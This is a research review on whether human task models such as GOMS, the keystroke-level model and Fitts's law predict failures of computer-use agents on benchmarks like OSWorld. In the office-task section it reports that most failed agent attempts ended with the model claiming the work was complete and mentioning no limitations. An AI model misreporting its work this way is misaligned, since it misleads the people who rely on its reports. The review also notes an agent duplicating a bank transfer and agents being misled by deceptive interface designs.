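# Do human interface task models predict where computer-use agents fail?

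## How human models measure task difficulty, and how agents use a screen

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design software they can use well. Since the late 1970s, researchers in the field have developed formulas that use a description of a screen task to estimate how long a practised person needs to complete it. The inputs are the distance to a button and its width, the number of items in a menu, the number of keys the person presses, and how often the person has to stop and think.

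A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on the same screens people use. It reads the display or its underlying structure and issues clicks, drags and keystrokes. Developers evaluate these agents by setting them tasks and counting how many end in the required state. It would help to know before testing which tasks an agent will get wrong and which of its mistakes could do harm. The human formulas are a reasonable starting point for such predictions because they are easy to apply and give a number for any task that an analyst can write out step by step.

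The human formulas predict how many seconds a task takes, while agent evaluations measure the share of attempts that succeed. For both people and agents, a task can take a long time with little risk of error, or be quick but easy to get wrong. A formula could therefore predict human times very accurately and still be useless for forecasting an agent's failures.

### GOMS and the keystroke-level model

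The work began with word processing at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Card (1978), in *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems*, timed people on several text editors, used the times to predict when an editor would outperform a typewriter, and modeled the user as someone pursuing goals. Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The psychology of human-computer interaction*, presented the approach at book length under the name GOMS, which stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules.

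For example, when a user deletes a file, the goal is to get rid of it. The operators are elementary acts such as pointing at an icon or pressing a button. A method is a sequence of operators that reaches the goal. There may be several methods, such as dragging the icon to the trash can or selecting the file and choosing Delete from a menu. A selection rule determines which one the user chooses, for instance "drag if the trash can is in view, otherwise use the menu".

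GOMS is a family of four models, according to John, Vera and colleagues in *Automating CPM-GOMS* (2002). Three treat the user's actions as a strict sequence. The fourth, CPM-GOMS, lets perception, thought and hand movement overlap, since a skilled user can start moving the mouse before looking at the target. It is based on the Model Human Processor, which MIT's *6.813/6.831 — User Interface Design & Implementation* describes as an engineering model that summarizes decades of psychology. CPM-GOMS charts a single careful mouse click as more than a dozen small steps, with 50 milliseconds for each act of thought and 100 for pressing the button. John, Vera and colleagues report that one CPM-GOMS analysis saved a telephone company $2 million a year.

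The keystroke-level model (KLM) is the simplest in the family and would be the easiest to apply to a large set of agent tasks. Card, Moran and Newell (1980) proposed it in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* to predict how long an expert takes to do a given task on a given system. The analyst chooses one method for doing the task, lists every elementary action in it, looks up a standard time for each action and adds up the times.

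The standard times differ slightly between sources. The table below compares those in Michigan Tech's course notes, *Goals, Operators, Methods, Selection (GOMS)*, with those Kieras (1993) recommends in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*.

| Operator | What the user does | Michigan Tech, seconds | Kieras, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key | 0.2 | 0.28 (range 0.12 to 1.2) |
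| K or BB | Clicks the mouse button | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P | Points at a target with the mouse | 1.1 | 1.1 (range 0.8 to 1.5) |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M | Prepares mentally for the next step | 1.35 | 1.2 (range 0.6 to 1.35) |
| R or W | Waits for the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |

With the Michigan Tech values the whole model is one line, in which each letter stands for the number of times the operator occurs and R for the total wait in seconds:

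T = 0.2 K + 1.1 P + 0.4 H + 1.35 M + R

Suppose a user has to click two buttons in turn and pauses to think before each click. Thinking (M), pointing (P) and clicking (K) take 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 seconds per button, so the task takes 5.3 seconds. With Kieras's shorter M, it takes 5.0 seconds.

Deciding where the user thinks is difficult because an observer can see a keystroke but not an M. The original procedure puts an M before every keystroke and pointing movement, then removes most of them by rule. An M is removed if the user fully anticipates the next action, such as clicking a button after pointing to it, or if it falls inside a string that the user types as one unit. Placing the Ms still requires judgment even with these rules, and Kieras calls it the hardest part of the method.

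The judgment matters considerably in the two-click example. If the first click opens a menu and the second picks an item from it, a practised user does not seem to pause in between. John, Prevas and colleagues cite data to this effect in *Predictive Human Performance Modeling Made Easy* (2004) and give a whole menu selection a single M, which lowers the two-click estimate from 5.3 seconds to 3.95. Their paper describes software that watches a designer demonstrate a task on a mock-up and then places every M by fixed rules: one before a click on a button, check box or link, one for a menu however many levels it has, and one before the action that leaves a text field. Calculating KLM totals for several hundred benchmark tasks would require a similar tool, because otherwise the difficulty scores would depend on the analyst.

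The KLM is usually used to compare designs. Kieras applies it to deleting a file on an old Macintosh, counting only the physical actions. Dragging the icon to a visible trash can and pointing back at the original window takes 3.5 seconds, for three pointing movements and two presses or releases of the button. A new Delete command in the File menu looks simpler but takes 4.8 seconds because it needs an extra mouse movement. When a window covers the trash can, dragging takes 6.3 seconds and the menu, still at 4.8, is faster. The KLM total for deleting a file therefore depends on the method and the screen. This matters for agents because an agent may choose a method that no analyst had in mind.

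### Pointing and choosing

The KLM's 1.1 seconds for pointing is an average over ordinary screens. Fitts's law gives the time for a particular target. The psychologist Paul Fitts published it in 1954. Most researchers in human-computer interaction now use a later version, the Shannon form, whose name comes from its likeness to Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

MT = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

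MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width along the line of movement. The constants a and b are fitted to measured movements and depend on the person and the device. The logarithmic term is the index of difficulty, measured in bits.

For a target 512 pixels away and 16 pixels wide, like a small icon, the index is log₂(512/16 + 1) = log₂ 33, or 5.04 bits. If the target is 64 pixels wide, the index is log₂(512/64 + 1) = log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Quadrupling the width lowers the index by a little under two bits, which saves about 0.28 seconds for a user whose slope b is 0.15 seconds per bit (a value chosen only for illustration).

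The index of difficulty depends only on the ratio of distance to width. A 64-pixel button 2,048 pixels away has the same index as a 16-pixel button 512 pixels away. Using the wrong width can therefore make an estimate inaccurate, as John, Prevas and colleagues found while building their software. The simulation they used gave 800 milliseconds for moving a hand between mouse and keyboard, twice the value that Card, Moran and Newell had observed. The program calculated this time with Fitts's law, but it had set the mouse and the keyboard's home row each to the size of a single key. More realistic sizes reduced the figure to about 600 milliseconds, and the rest of the gap remained unexplained.

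The Hick-Hyman law does for choosing what Fitts's law does for pointing. William Hick and Ray Hyman found in the early 1950s that the time people take to react rises with the information in the choice:

RT = a + b × H

H is again in bits. In Hick's version, a choice among n equally likely options has log₂(n + 1) bits, where the extra 1 accounts for the possibility that no response is needed. Seven equally likely options give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and fifteen give 4. Many textbooks drop the extra 1 and use log₂ n, which gives 2.81 bits for seven options. The difference rarely matters, but two studies that report bits may have used different formulas.

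When some options are more likely than others, H is the sum over all options of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of choosing that option. This total is smaller than it would be if all the options were equally likely. Four equally likely radio buttons carry 2 bits, but if users pick the first button 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the choice carries only 1.36 bits. Michigan Tech's notes give the extreme case of a dialog box with only an OK button. The user is certain to press it, so the press conveys no information.

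### What the formulas take for granted

According to Michigan Tech's summary, GOMS models represent an expert who makes no mistakes and does not have to search for the right action. The analyst supplies the method, working out the best way to do the task before adding up any times. Kieras reserves the M operator for routine pauses, such as recalling a filename or finding an item on the screen, and excludes problem-solving. Where two designs call for different kinds of thinking, he suggests leaving the thinking out and pretending that the user has the answers ready on a yellow pad beside the keyboard.

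The KLM predicts time, and its estimate can fall even as the risk of error rises. Kieras estimates the time a newcomer and an experienced user each need for the same trash-can deletion. The newcomer checks the screen after every step and needs seven Ms, which brings the total to 11.9 seconds. (Kieras prints 12.6, apparently an arithmetic slip, since seven Ms at 1.2 seconds plus 3.5 seconds of movement make 11.9.) The experienced user needs two Ms and 5.9 seconds. Part of the difference comes from skipping the checks, which Kieras notes sometimes causes experienced users to make errors. The KLM has no term for those errors, so its estimate is lower for the less careful performance. This omission is harmless when comparing two menu designs, but it is a serious gap in a difficulty scale meant to forecast failures.

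The standard formulas, which have fixed constants and which anyone can apply quickly, predict how long a competent person takes when everything goes right. Other methods do address error. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) list learning and errors, alongside time and the order of operators, among the things that variants of GOMS have predicted. Other researchers have modeled how often people miss a target, and safety engineers have their own methods for estimating human error.

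The formulas also predict times for people in general. According to Michigan Tech's notes, users can vary by as much as 100%, which is too much to predict how long one person will take. The formulas can still predict which of two designs will be slower. If they are useful for agents, it is probably for ranking tasks from easier to harder rather than for estimating times in seconds.

### How an agent works a screen

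An agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation of the screen, reasons about what to do next, and issues an action. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark of 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In one small example, a spreadsheet lists supplies for May and June, and the June total is missing. The agent looks at a screenshot, clicks at the coordinates (210, 237) to select the empty cell, types "200", presses Enter, and calls a tool named finish. A grading program that uses no AI then opens the saved file and checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

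A KLM analyst could estimate how long the same task would take a person, who would think, point and click on the cell (M, P, K), move a hand to the keyboard (H), type three digits (K, K, K), check them and press Enter (M, K). With the Michigan Tech values, that makes 5.2 seconds. The sum leaves out reading 130, 52 and 18 off the screen and adding them to get 200. An analyst who followed Kieras would put that step on the yellow pad, but an analysis of an agent has to include it, because the strongest agents lose most of their points by misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and attributed between 48% and 100% of each one's lost points to misreading. Five models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. These figures are about failures and come from one benchmark of office work, but they are an early warning that the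 KLM assigns times to actions that good agents, at least on these tasks, no longer get wrong.

The prompt told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the model's final report said the work was done and mentioned no limitations. The KLM, by contrast, represents checking as one more M, which takes 1.35 seconds and always succeeds.

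The mistakes an agent can make depend on what it receives and what it can do, which researchers call its observation and action space. The agent may receive a plain screenshot, a marked screenshot in which the harness has drawn a numbered box around each control, or an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text list of the controls with their names and roles, like the one used by screen-reading software for blind users. To click, the agent may have to give pixel coordinates, or it may be able to name an element ("click button 14"). Some harnesses also let it write and run code, which can bypass the screen.

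Grounding is the step from a description such as "the Save button" to the right place or element. An agent that works from pixels must produce coordinates inside the button, and a small button leaves less room for error. An agent with an accessibility tree only has to pick the right line from a list, so the button's width doesn't matter. Neither agent has to move a hand 512 pixels to reach the target. The same task can therefore have one index of difficulty for people but place different demands on two agents that receive different inputs.

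Artificial Analysis measured how much the action space matters on its own tasks. In the main test the agents had only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no accessibility tree and no access to the files. The firm then gave the same models the same files and replaced the browser with code tools. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and the cost fell much further than the score rose: an attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra went from $0.17 to $0.087, and one by Claude Opus 5.5 from $2.90 to $0.94. For models this strong the choice of action space changed the interaction cost, meaning the effort spent on a task whether or not it succeeds, a good deal more than it changed the success rate. (There was little room for the success rate to rise, since the best browser score was already 98%.)

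### Where the best agents stand

Desktop agents are usually tested on *OSWorld*, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong, Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon and Waterloo that gives agents tasks in real operating systems. Its maintainers repaired faulty examples in July 2025 and renamed the result OSWorld-Verified. The human baseline, which gentic.news gives as 72.4%, comes from the original benchmark, where the testers were computer science students new to the tasks. They failed more than a quarter of the time, whereas a KLM analyst would have assumed no failures.

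Agents have passed that baseline by a wide margin. In June 2026, the table in R&D World (2026) had Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. It also lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without an accessibility tree or coding actions, the setting closest to a person using a mouse. The top score on the leaderboard site Steel.dev, last checked in October, is 86.1%. The boards accept different entries, so the exact ranking means little, but the best agents score roughly 85% to 90%.

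Because this left little room for scores to improve, the maintainers released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes it as 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Graders check each task at about 27 weighted checkpoints, which allows two kinds of score. Full completion counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, and partial credit averages the share of checkpoints passed.

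Partial-credit scores are much higher than full-completion scores. Steel.dev lists one Alibaba model at 21.5% for partial credit and 2.8% for full completion. The best partial-credit scores are close together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on a subset of tasks that run without internet access. For full completion, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%. That score may not be comparable with the others, since OpenAI notes that Anthropic's own report on the model used modified tasks and grading. The best current scores may be somewhat higher, because none of these figures covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model, with better computer use.

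In OpenAI's latency simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The faster model was also more accurate, so an agent's running time cannot be used as a proxy for its chance of success. The comparison covers two agents on one set of tasks and does not show whether slow tasks fail more often than quick ones.

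### What it takes to predict

To test whether a human task model predicts agent failures, an analyst first uses it to give each task a difficulty score, such as a KLM total, an index of difficulty, or the number of bits in a choice. The analyst fixes these scores before any agent attempts the tasks, because it is easy to call a task hard after an agent has failed it. Once the agents have attempted the tasks, the analyst measures how closely the scores track the success rates.

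The usual measure of how well difficulty predicts success is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. If tasks rated harder fail more often, the correlation between difficulty and success rate will be negative. The square of r is the share of the variance explained, which is how much of the variation in success rate between tasks difficulty accounts for if the relation is a straight line. A correlation of −0.5 explains only 25% of the variance, and one of −0.3 explains 9%. A correlation of that size may be real but still not help someone decide whether to trust an agent with a particular job.

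The fewer tasks a study has, the stronger a correlation must be to distinguish it from chance. With the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a correlation must reach about 0.19 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 52 tasks it must reach about 0.27.

Chance also limits how much of the variance in an agent's results a predictor can explain. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a true success rate of 90% and the other half 50%, and a predictor assigns every task its correct rate. If the agent attempts each task once, every result is a pass or a fail, and this perfect predictor explains only 19% of the variance. With five attempts per task, it explains 54%. Yutori's table gives a single run for Claude Fable 5, while Steel.dev's entry for Claude Mythos Preview averages five, so the same predictor could look weak against the first set of results and decent against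 the second.

The most demanding requirement is testing the formula on tasks that were not used to fit it. An analyst with 108 tasks and twenty features will find some combination that fits the known results, but that combination may not predict the results of the next hundred tasks. The human models have a good record of prediction in their own domain. John, Vera and colleagues describe GOMS predictions of skilled performance as accurate and "often zero-parameter", which means that the constants came from earlier experiments and the analyst adjusted nothing for the task. Gray, John and Atwood also tested a GOMS model outside the laboratory, on experts doing real work. This record does not transfer directly to agents, because the KLM predicts seconds, and converting seconds into a probability of failure takes at least two new constants, which have to be fitted to agent data. The fitted formula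 then has to be tested on separate tasks. It should also predict failure better than something simple, such as a count of the steps in the task, to justify the added complexity of Ms and logarithms.

Finally, testing these predictions requires failures, and the easier benchmarks are running out of them. On the Artificial Analysis office tasks, two of the 52 account for all the points that Claude Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those that GPT-6 Astra lost. Both require the model to follow a drawn line, and it is hard to see which operator count would have singled them out in advance. A score of 86% on OSWorld-Verified leaves around 50 failures in 361 tasks. Even an agent that fully completes 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks fails on about 63, but these tasks are very different from those the KLM was made for. At 2.65 seconds a round, 1.6 hours would hold more than 2,000 rounds of think, point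 and click, whereas Steel.dev reports an average of roughly 318 tool calls per task. Code and batched actions may account for some of the difference. Much of the rest is presumably time that people spend reading and working things out, which the KLM does not count.

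## Three views on whether human difficulty carries over to agents

Researchers seldom argue directly about whether Fitts's law or the KLM applies to agents, but their work suggests three answers. On what can be called the task view, difficulty is a property of the task, so whatever slows a person down will also make an agent fail more often. On the human-limits view, the formulas describe human hands, eyes and memory, which agents do not have. On the refitting view, analysts should still break a task into parts, but they should measure each part again with agents and predict failures instead of completion times.

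### The task view

Suppose a target is equally likely to be anywhere on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Specifying the location of a 16-pixel square takes about 13 bits of information (log₂(1920/16) for the horizontal position plus log₂(1080/16) for the vertical). A 64-pixel square takes about 9 bits. An agent that outputs coordinates has to supply this information even though it has no hand to move. Choosing from a menu also takes information, and a long procedure requires many such choices.

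The human laws can be read the same way. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick's result implies that people gain information at a constant rate however many options they face. Fitts found a roughly constant rate for pointing. If so, the number of bits measures what the task demands, and only the rate is specific to people. *Interactive Inference* (2025) derives the Hick-Hyman law by treating choice as a Bayesian update that narrows a set of possible targets to one, which software can also do.

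*Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) gives the most general version of the idea. Its model decision-maker starts with a default strategy and improves it by processing information. The amount of processing determines the highest average score that any decision-maker can achieve, "irrespective of the underlying mechanism".

The task view also draws support from how developers build agents. Software designers place and label controls so that people can find them, and agents learn from material that people produced. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) argues for agents with "human-like embodiment", which see only the rendered screen and act only through operations such as clicking on pixels. *UI-TARS* (2025) also favours working from the raw screenshot, by analogy with how people perceive their surroundings.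 Both papers argue about how to build agents, and neither claims that agents will struggle with the same tasks as people. Still, the closer an agent's inputs and outputs are to a person's, the fewer reasons there are for the two to struggle with different tasks.

Humans and agents seem to share some difficulties. *Instruction Agent* (2025) lists unfamiliar controls that "even humans find challenging" among the obstacles for agents, and describes a method that gets past many such obstacles with a single human demonstration. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agent difficulty broadly follows the time people are expected to need, except that few of the tasks people find easy were easy for agents.

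### The human-limits view

The 13-bit calculation leaves out the distance the pointer has to travel, which doesn't affect the coordinates an agent emits. The information argument therefore gives reason to expect target size to affect agents, but no reason to expect distance to.

*An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulated user that has to move a mouse to its target and follows Fitts's law with the same slope as a human user. The program's designers gave it something like a hand, so the result suggests that the law comes from steering a pointer, although supporters of the task view could count it as a success because a program follows the law.

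Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, state the human-limits view most strongly. Menus, tabs and dialog boxes split one large choice into several small ones because people have limited working memory, forget exact commands and are good at recognising things by sight. Wang et al. write that these assumptions "do not hold for LLMs", the large language models that drive agents. These models can take in far more text at once than people can and produce exact commands reliably, but their vision is comparatively weak. Dragging a scrollbar suits a person who can make three to five adjustments a second, but the models of 2025 took 10 seconds to two minutes or more each time they looked at the screen and responded.

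Wang and colleagues give the example of turning the background of every slide in a presentation blue. In PowerPoint this takes six clicks, from the Design tab to Apply to All. With the Michigan Tech values, the pointing and clicking takes 7.8 seconds, not counting mental operators. Wang and colleagues built a software layer that lets the model name just two controls, Blue and Apply to All, and the layer works out the clicks. On tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, adding the layer to an existing agent raised its success rate by 29.6 percentage points and cut the number of steps by 43.5%. This is good evidence that navigating menus causes agents to fail, but it does not refute the task view, because a task with fewer steps is also easier under the KLM.

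*OS-MAP* (2025) found that agents built on proprietary models often preferred using a command line or a direct web address to clicking through the interface. In those cases, a KLM total for the clicks would count steps the agent never took.

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) say in *OS-Omni* that human and agent difficulty can "diverge sharply". Their benchmark has 300 tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, including 12 that involve both a desktop and a phone. People cope well with small layout changes, hidden save states and unexpected dialog boxes, but may be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit. They are brittle when the layout is dense, the task requires remembering a lot, shortcuts differ between platforms, or success depends on confirming that a file has been saved or exported.

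The time a step takes can be a poor measure of its consequences. An agent can fail a whole task by not saving a file, even though pressing Ctrl+S takes two keystrokes, or 0.4 seconds in the KLM, compared with the roughly 200 seconds a person needs for the average *OS-Omni* task.

Shen and colleagues list forgotten values and repeated subgoals among agents' typical failures, which gives some reason to doubt the claim that agents are free of human limits. Wang and colleagues, however, count a large memory among a model's strengths. Both could be right, because the *OS-Omni* agents received only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps by default, so some of the forgetting may come from the harness rather than the model.

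The benchmark's results by platform are harder for the task view to explain. The annotators adjusted the tasks so that those on different platforms took people roughly the same number of steps. People succeeded on 74.6% of the Linux tasks and 75.2% of the iOS tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 95.8% of the Linux tasks but 18.8% of the iOS tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 85.4% and 41.7%. A difficulty scale based on human steps would not have predicted these gaps.

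A defender of the task view could reply that the KLM assumes a practised user, and these agents may have had much more practice on Linux than on iPhones. The agents also had to write their actions in a different format on each system. Either explanation would mean the scale needs a term for something other than the task.

### The refitting view

Supporters of refitting accept that the human constants are wrong for agents but think the decomposition is worth keeping. *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KLM's decomposition but replaces its seconds with counts of key presses and reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates while working out what to do. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) similarly rates how hard it is to choose a control on a phone screen. A choice is easy if the right control has a clear label that closely matches the instruction,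 and hard if several controls look alike or the right one has an abstract appearance. These ratings depend on how easily the options can be confused, whereas difficulty under the Hick-Hyman law depends on their number and probabilities.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tested a set of design rules adapted for agents. They started from usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten rules of thumb, which designers use to judge how easy an interface is for people to use. Five seemed to carry over directly to agents: consistency, efficient workflows, letting users recognise things instead of recalling them, preventing errors, and helping users recover from them.

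The other five needed changes. Nielsen asks designers to keep the system's status visible, for example, but a message that appears only briefly or while the pointer hovers over a button can fall between two of an agent's screenshots. A minimalist design may replace words with icons, which give an agent less information. Someone who has held a book can understand why swiping turns a page, but an agent may not infer it.

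Liu and colleagues therefore added four rules for agents. To test them, they kept the agents fixed and varied the interface, as *A Decade in a Day* (2026) also does, whereas most benchmarks keep the interface fixed and compare agents. They built versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions. The baseline followed Nielsen's rules, and each revised version added either one of the new rules or all four. The agents attempted the same tasks in the baseline and revised versions, with at most 30 steps per attempt. The agents were Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that reads images and text; OpenCUA-7B, which was trained for computer use; and Agent-S3, which combines GPT-5.4-Mini for planning with a smaller model for grounding.

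| Rule added | Qwen3-VL success, % | OpenCUA success, % | Agent-S3 success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Make states and labels easy to see | 13 → 31 | 12 → 32 | 26 → 49 |
| B. Keep layout and controls consistent | 26 → 38 | 13 → 23 | 18 → 45 |
| C. Give explicit controls at every step | 10 → 30 | 15 → 35 | 20 → 40 |
| D. Offer documentation as ready-made skills | 3 → 38 | 8 → 23 | 18 → 41 |
| All four | 13 → 59 | 12 → 54 | 21 → 61 |

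Success rose in all fifteen comparisons. With all four rules applied, average running time also fell, for example from 280 to 140 seconds for Agent-S3. Rule C on its own at least doubled the success rates of OpenCUA and Agent-S3 without making either faster, so a model of time alone would not have predicted the improvement.

Some of the revisions should help people too. Larger buttons lower the index of difficulty in Fitts's law, and image-rotation buttons replace an awkward drag. The law has no term for other revisions, such as labels that stay visible. Rule A combined larger buttons with visible labels, so its results do not show how much button size contributed.

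Four volunteers compared screenshots of the baseline and revised versions and mostly rated them equal in looks, fluency, layout and usability. If the two versions are equally easy for people, the revisions made the tasks easier for agents but not for people. But the volunteers only looked at screenshots, and nobody timed them doing the tasks. The agents' gains are also probably larger than they would be on everyday work, because Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on the parts of the screen they had changed, and because the agents were far from the strongest available.

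The experiment also shows why the outcome needs refitting along with the parts. Under rule A, Agent-S3's grounding errors fell from 42% of attempts to 12%, but its reasoning errors rose from 25% to 37%. A language model assigned these causes, and human annotators found similar shifts. Apparently, some attempts that would have ended with a wrong click now got far enough to fail for another reason. In the KLM, saving a second on pointing saves a second on the task, but failures don't add up this way because removing one cause can expose another.

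### From time to error

The usual reason for expecting the time a task takes a person to predict agent failures is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the standard models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options and responds when the evidence reaches a threshold. A high threshold gives the noise time to average out, so the response is slower but more likely to be correct. A person who is free to wait can take longer over a harder choice and still get it right.

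People make more errors when they can't wait before acting. Schach and colleagues had ten people reach for one of four overlapping targets and limited how long they could plan before moving. Their movements were generally less precise when they had less time to plan.

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that apply the same number of layers each time they produce a token. A model that must answer in one pass, without written reasoning, cannot use more computation when a choice is harder, so a harder choice can only make it less accurate.

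Information theory gives a lower limit on the error. Suppose a model extracts I bits from the screen about which of N equally likely options is correct. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, its error rate ε must satisfy

h(ε) + ε log₂(N − 1) ≥ log₂ N − I

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 2 bits, the model can be right every time if there are four options. With eight options it must be wrong at least 14% of the time, and with sixteen at least 29%. The same reasoning run the other way gives Hick's law, as *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* explains: a person who keeps the error rate low needs more information when there are more options, and gathering it takes time.

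The argument is convincing only if the information is scarce. A model that extracts 10 bits could distinguish sixteen options perfectly, and adding sixteen more need not reduce its accuracy. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small one-pass model depends on how many options it receives, but a leading agent may extract more information than it needs to choose from an ordinary menu.

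Transformers are also limited on multistep problems. Without written reasoning, a transformer must solve the whole problem in one pass of fixed depth, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) links this to systematically poor results on multistep tasks. Written reasoning loosens the limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T reasoning steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) of size T can solve. This lets a model use more tokens on problems where a person would take more time.

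Some evidence suggests that models do roughly this. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, and that the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for one model, DeepSeek-R1, this correlation was 0.97 across types of problem but averaged only 0.57 within a type, which explains about a third of the variance. Critics have suggested that the long answers may reflect a learned habit of wordiness.

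Hu and Wang found that the match with human times stayed much the same when they changed a model's effort setting. However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on some tasks, which weakens this support. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) also found no general correspondence between token counts and human response times on tasks with made-up words.

Extra reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts. Thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 to 85 seconds. GPT reached 97.0% in fast mode and was slower and slightly less accurate in thinking mode.

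An agent that reasons at length may use more tokens on a task that takes people longer, without failing more often. It would fail when it runs out of steps, stops reasoning too soon, or misreads the screen, as in the Artificial Analysis office tasks.

### Where the views make different predictions

The views disagree about six things that experiments can test.

| Question | Task view | Human-limits view | Refitting view |
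|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | A higher index of difficulty means more missed clicks | Distance has no effect, and size has none if the agent can name the element | Misses depend on target size relative to the agent's own aiming error |
| Choice | Errors rise with the bits in the choice | A long menu is no harder than a short one | Similar-looking options matter more than their number |
| Length | Tasks that take people longer fail more often | Human steps say little, because agents take other routes | Failures depend on the agent's own steps and the risk in each |
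| Mental load | Whatever taxes people also taxes agents | Arithmetic and recall are cheap for agents, while seeing is hard | Reading and reasoning need separate measures |
| Unsafe actions | Harder tasks produce more harmful slips | Different things mislead people and agents | Harm needs its own outcome measure |
| Common scale | One scale can serve both people and agents | A human scale will misrank tasks for agents | Each observation and action space needs its own fitted scale |

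Pointing allows the cleanest test because an experimenter can move a button farther from the pointer without changing its size. If agents miss the button no more often, the distance term in Fitts's law doesn't help predict their misses, even if button size does. To test choice, the experimenter can add options that look nothing like the target, then replace them with near-copies of it.

An unsafe action that is easy to perform can do as much harm as a hard one. Shen and colleagues describe one attempt in which an agent using a mock banking app submitted the same transfer twice. Under KLM, the second transfer is no harder than the first. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines screens designed to manipulate their users and argues that agents do not distribute attention as people do. An agent may choose a bright, deceptive button or overlook a small opt-out link that a person would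 notice.

A common difficulty scale has to apply to agents that do the same task in different ways. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested screen agents and command-line agents on the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same checks. The best screen agent fully passed 59.1% of them, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%, or 69.3% after the researchers extended its set of skills. Screen agents struggled to act reliably through long workflows, while command-line agents lacked some of the commands they needed. A task's KLM total, calculated for the on-screen method, would be the same in all three cases.

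## Do target size and distance predict missed clicks and failed drags?

An agent that outputs coordinates should miss narrower targets more often, but the distance to the target should make no difference. Fitts's law cannot be used to predict how much the miss rate rises as targets narrow, because it assumes that people miss about 4% of targets whatever their size. Researchers have another formula that predicts how often people miss, and part of it also applies to agents.

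### How often people miss

Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, derived the formula from Fitts's law itself. When people click on the same target many times, their clicks scatter around its centre in roughly a normal distribution, and the scatter widens when they hurry. The effective width, Wₑ, is the width of a target that would catch about 96% of the clicks. For someone who takes exactly as long as Fitts's law predicts, it equals the real width. For someone who takes some other time T, the model puts T into Fitts's law and solves for the width:

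Wₑ = D / (2^((T − a)/b) − 1)

The chance of a miss then depends on how the real width W compares with the effective width:

P(miss) = 1 − erf(z/√2), where z = 2.066 × W/Wₑ

Here erf is the error function, and erf(z/√2) is the share of a normal distribution that lies within z standard deviations of its centre. When W equals Wₑ, that share is 96%.

For a 32-pixel target 320 pixels away and a user with a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.2 seconds per bit, Fitts's law predicts a movement time of 0.79 seconds. At that speed, the user misses 4% of the time. If the same user takes only 0.55 seconds, the effective width grows to 85 pixels and the predicted miss rate rises to 44%.

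To test the model, Wobbrock and colleagues had 16 people click in time with a metronome, at speeds from much faster than Fitts's law predicts to somewhat slower. Across 28,800 clicks and 90 combinations of width, distance and speed, the model explained 96% of the variance in error rates. That is a far better fit than any in the literature on agents, though the metronome helped by making people commit many more errors than usual.

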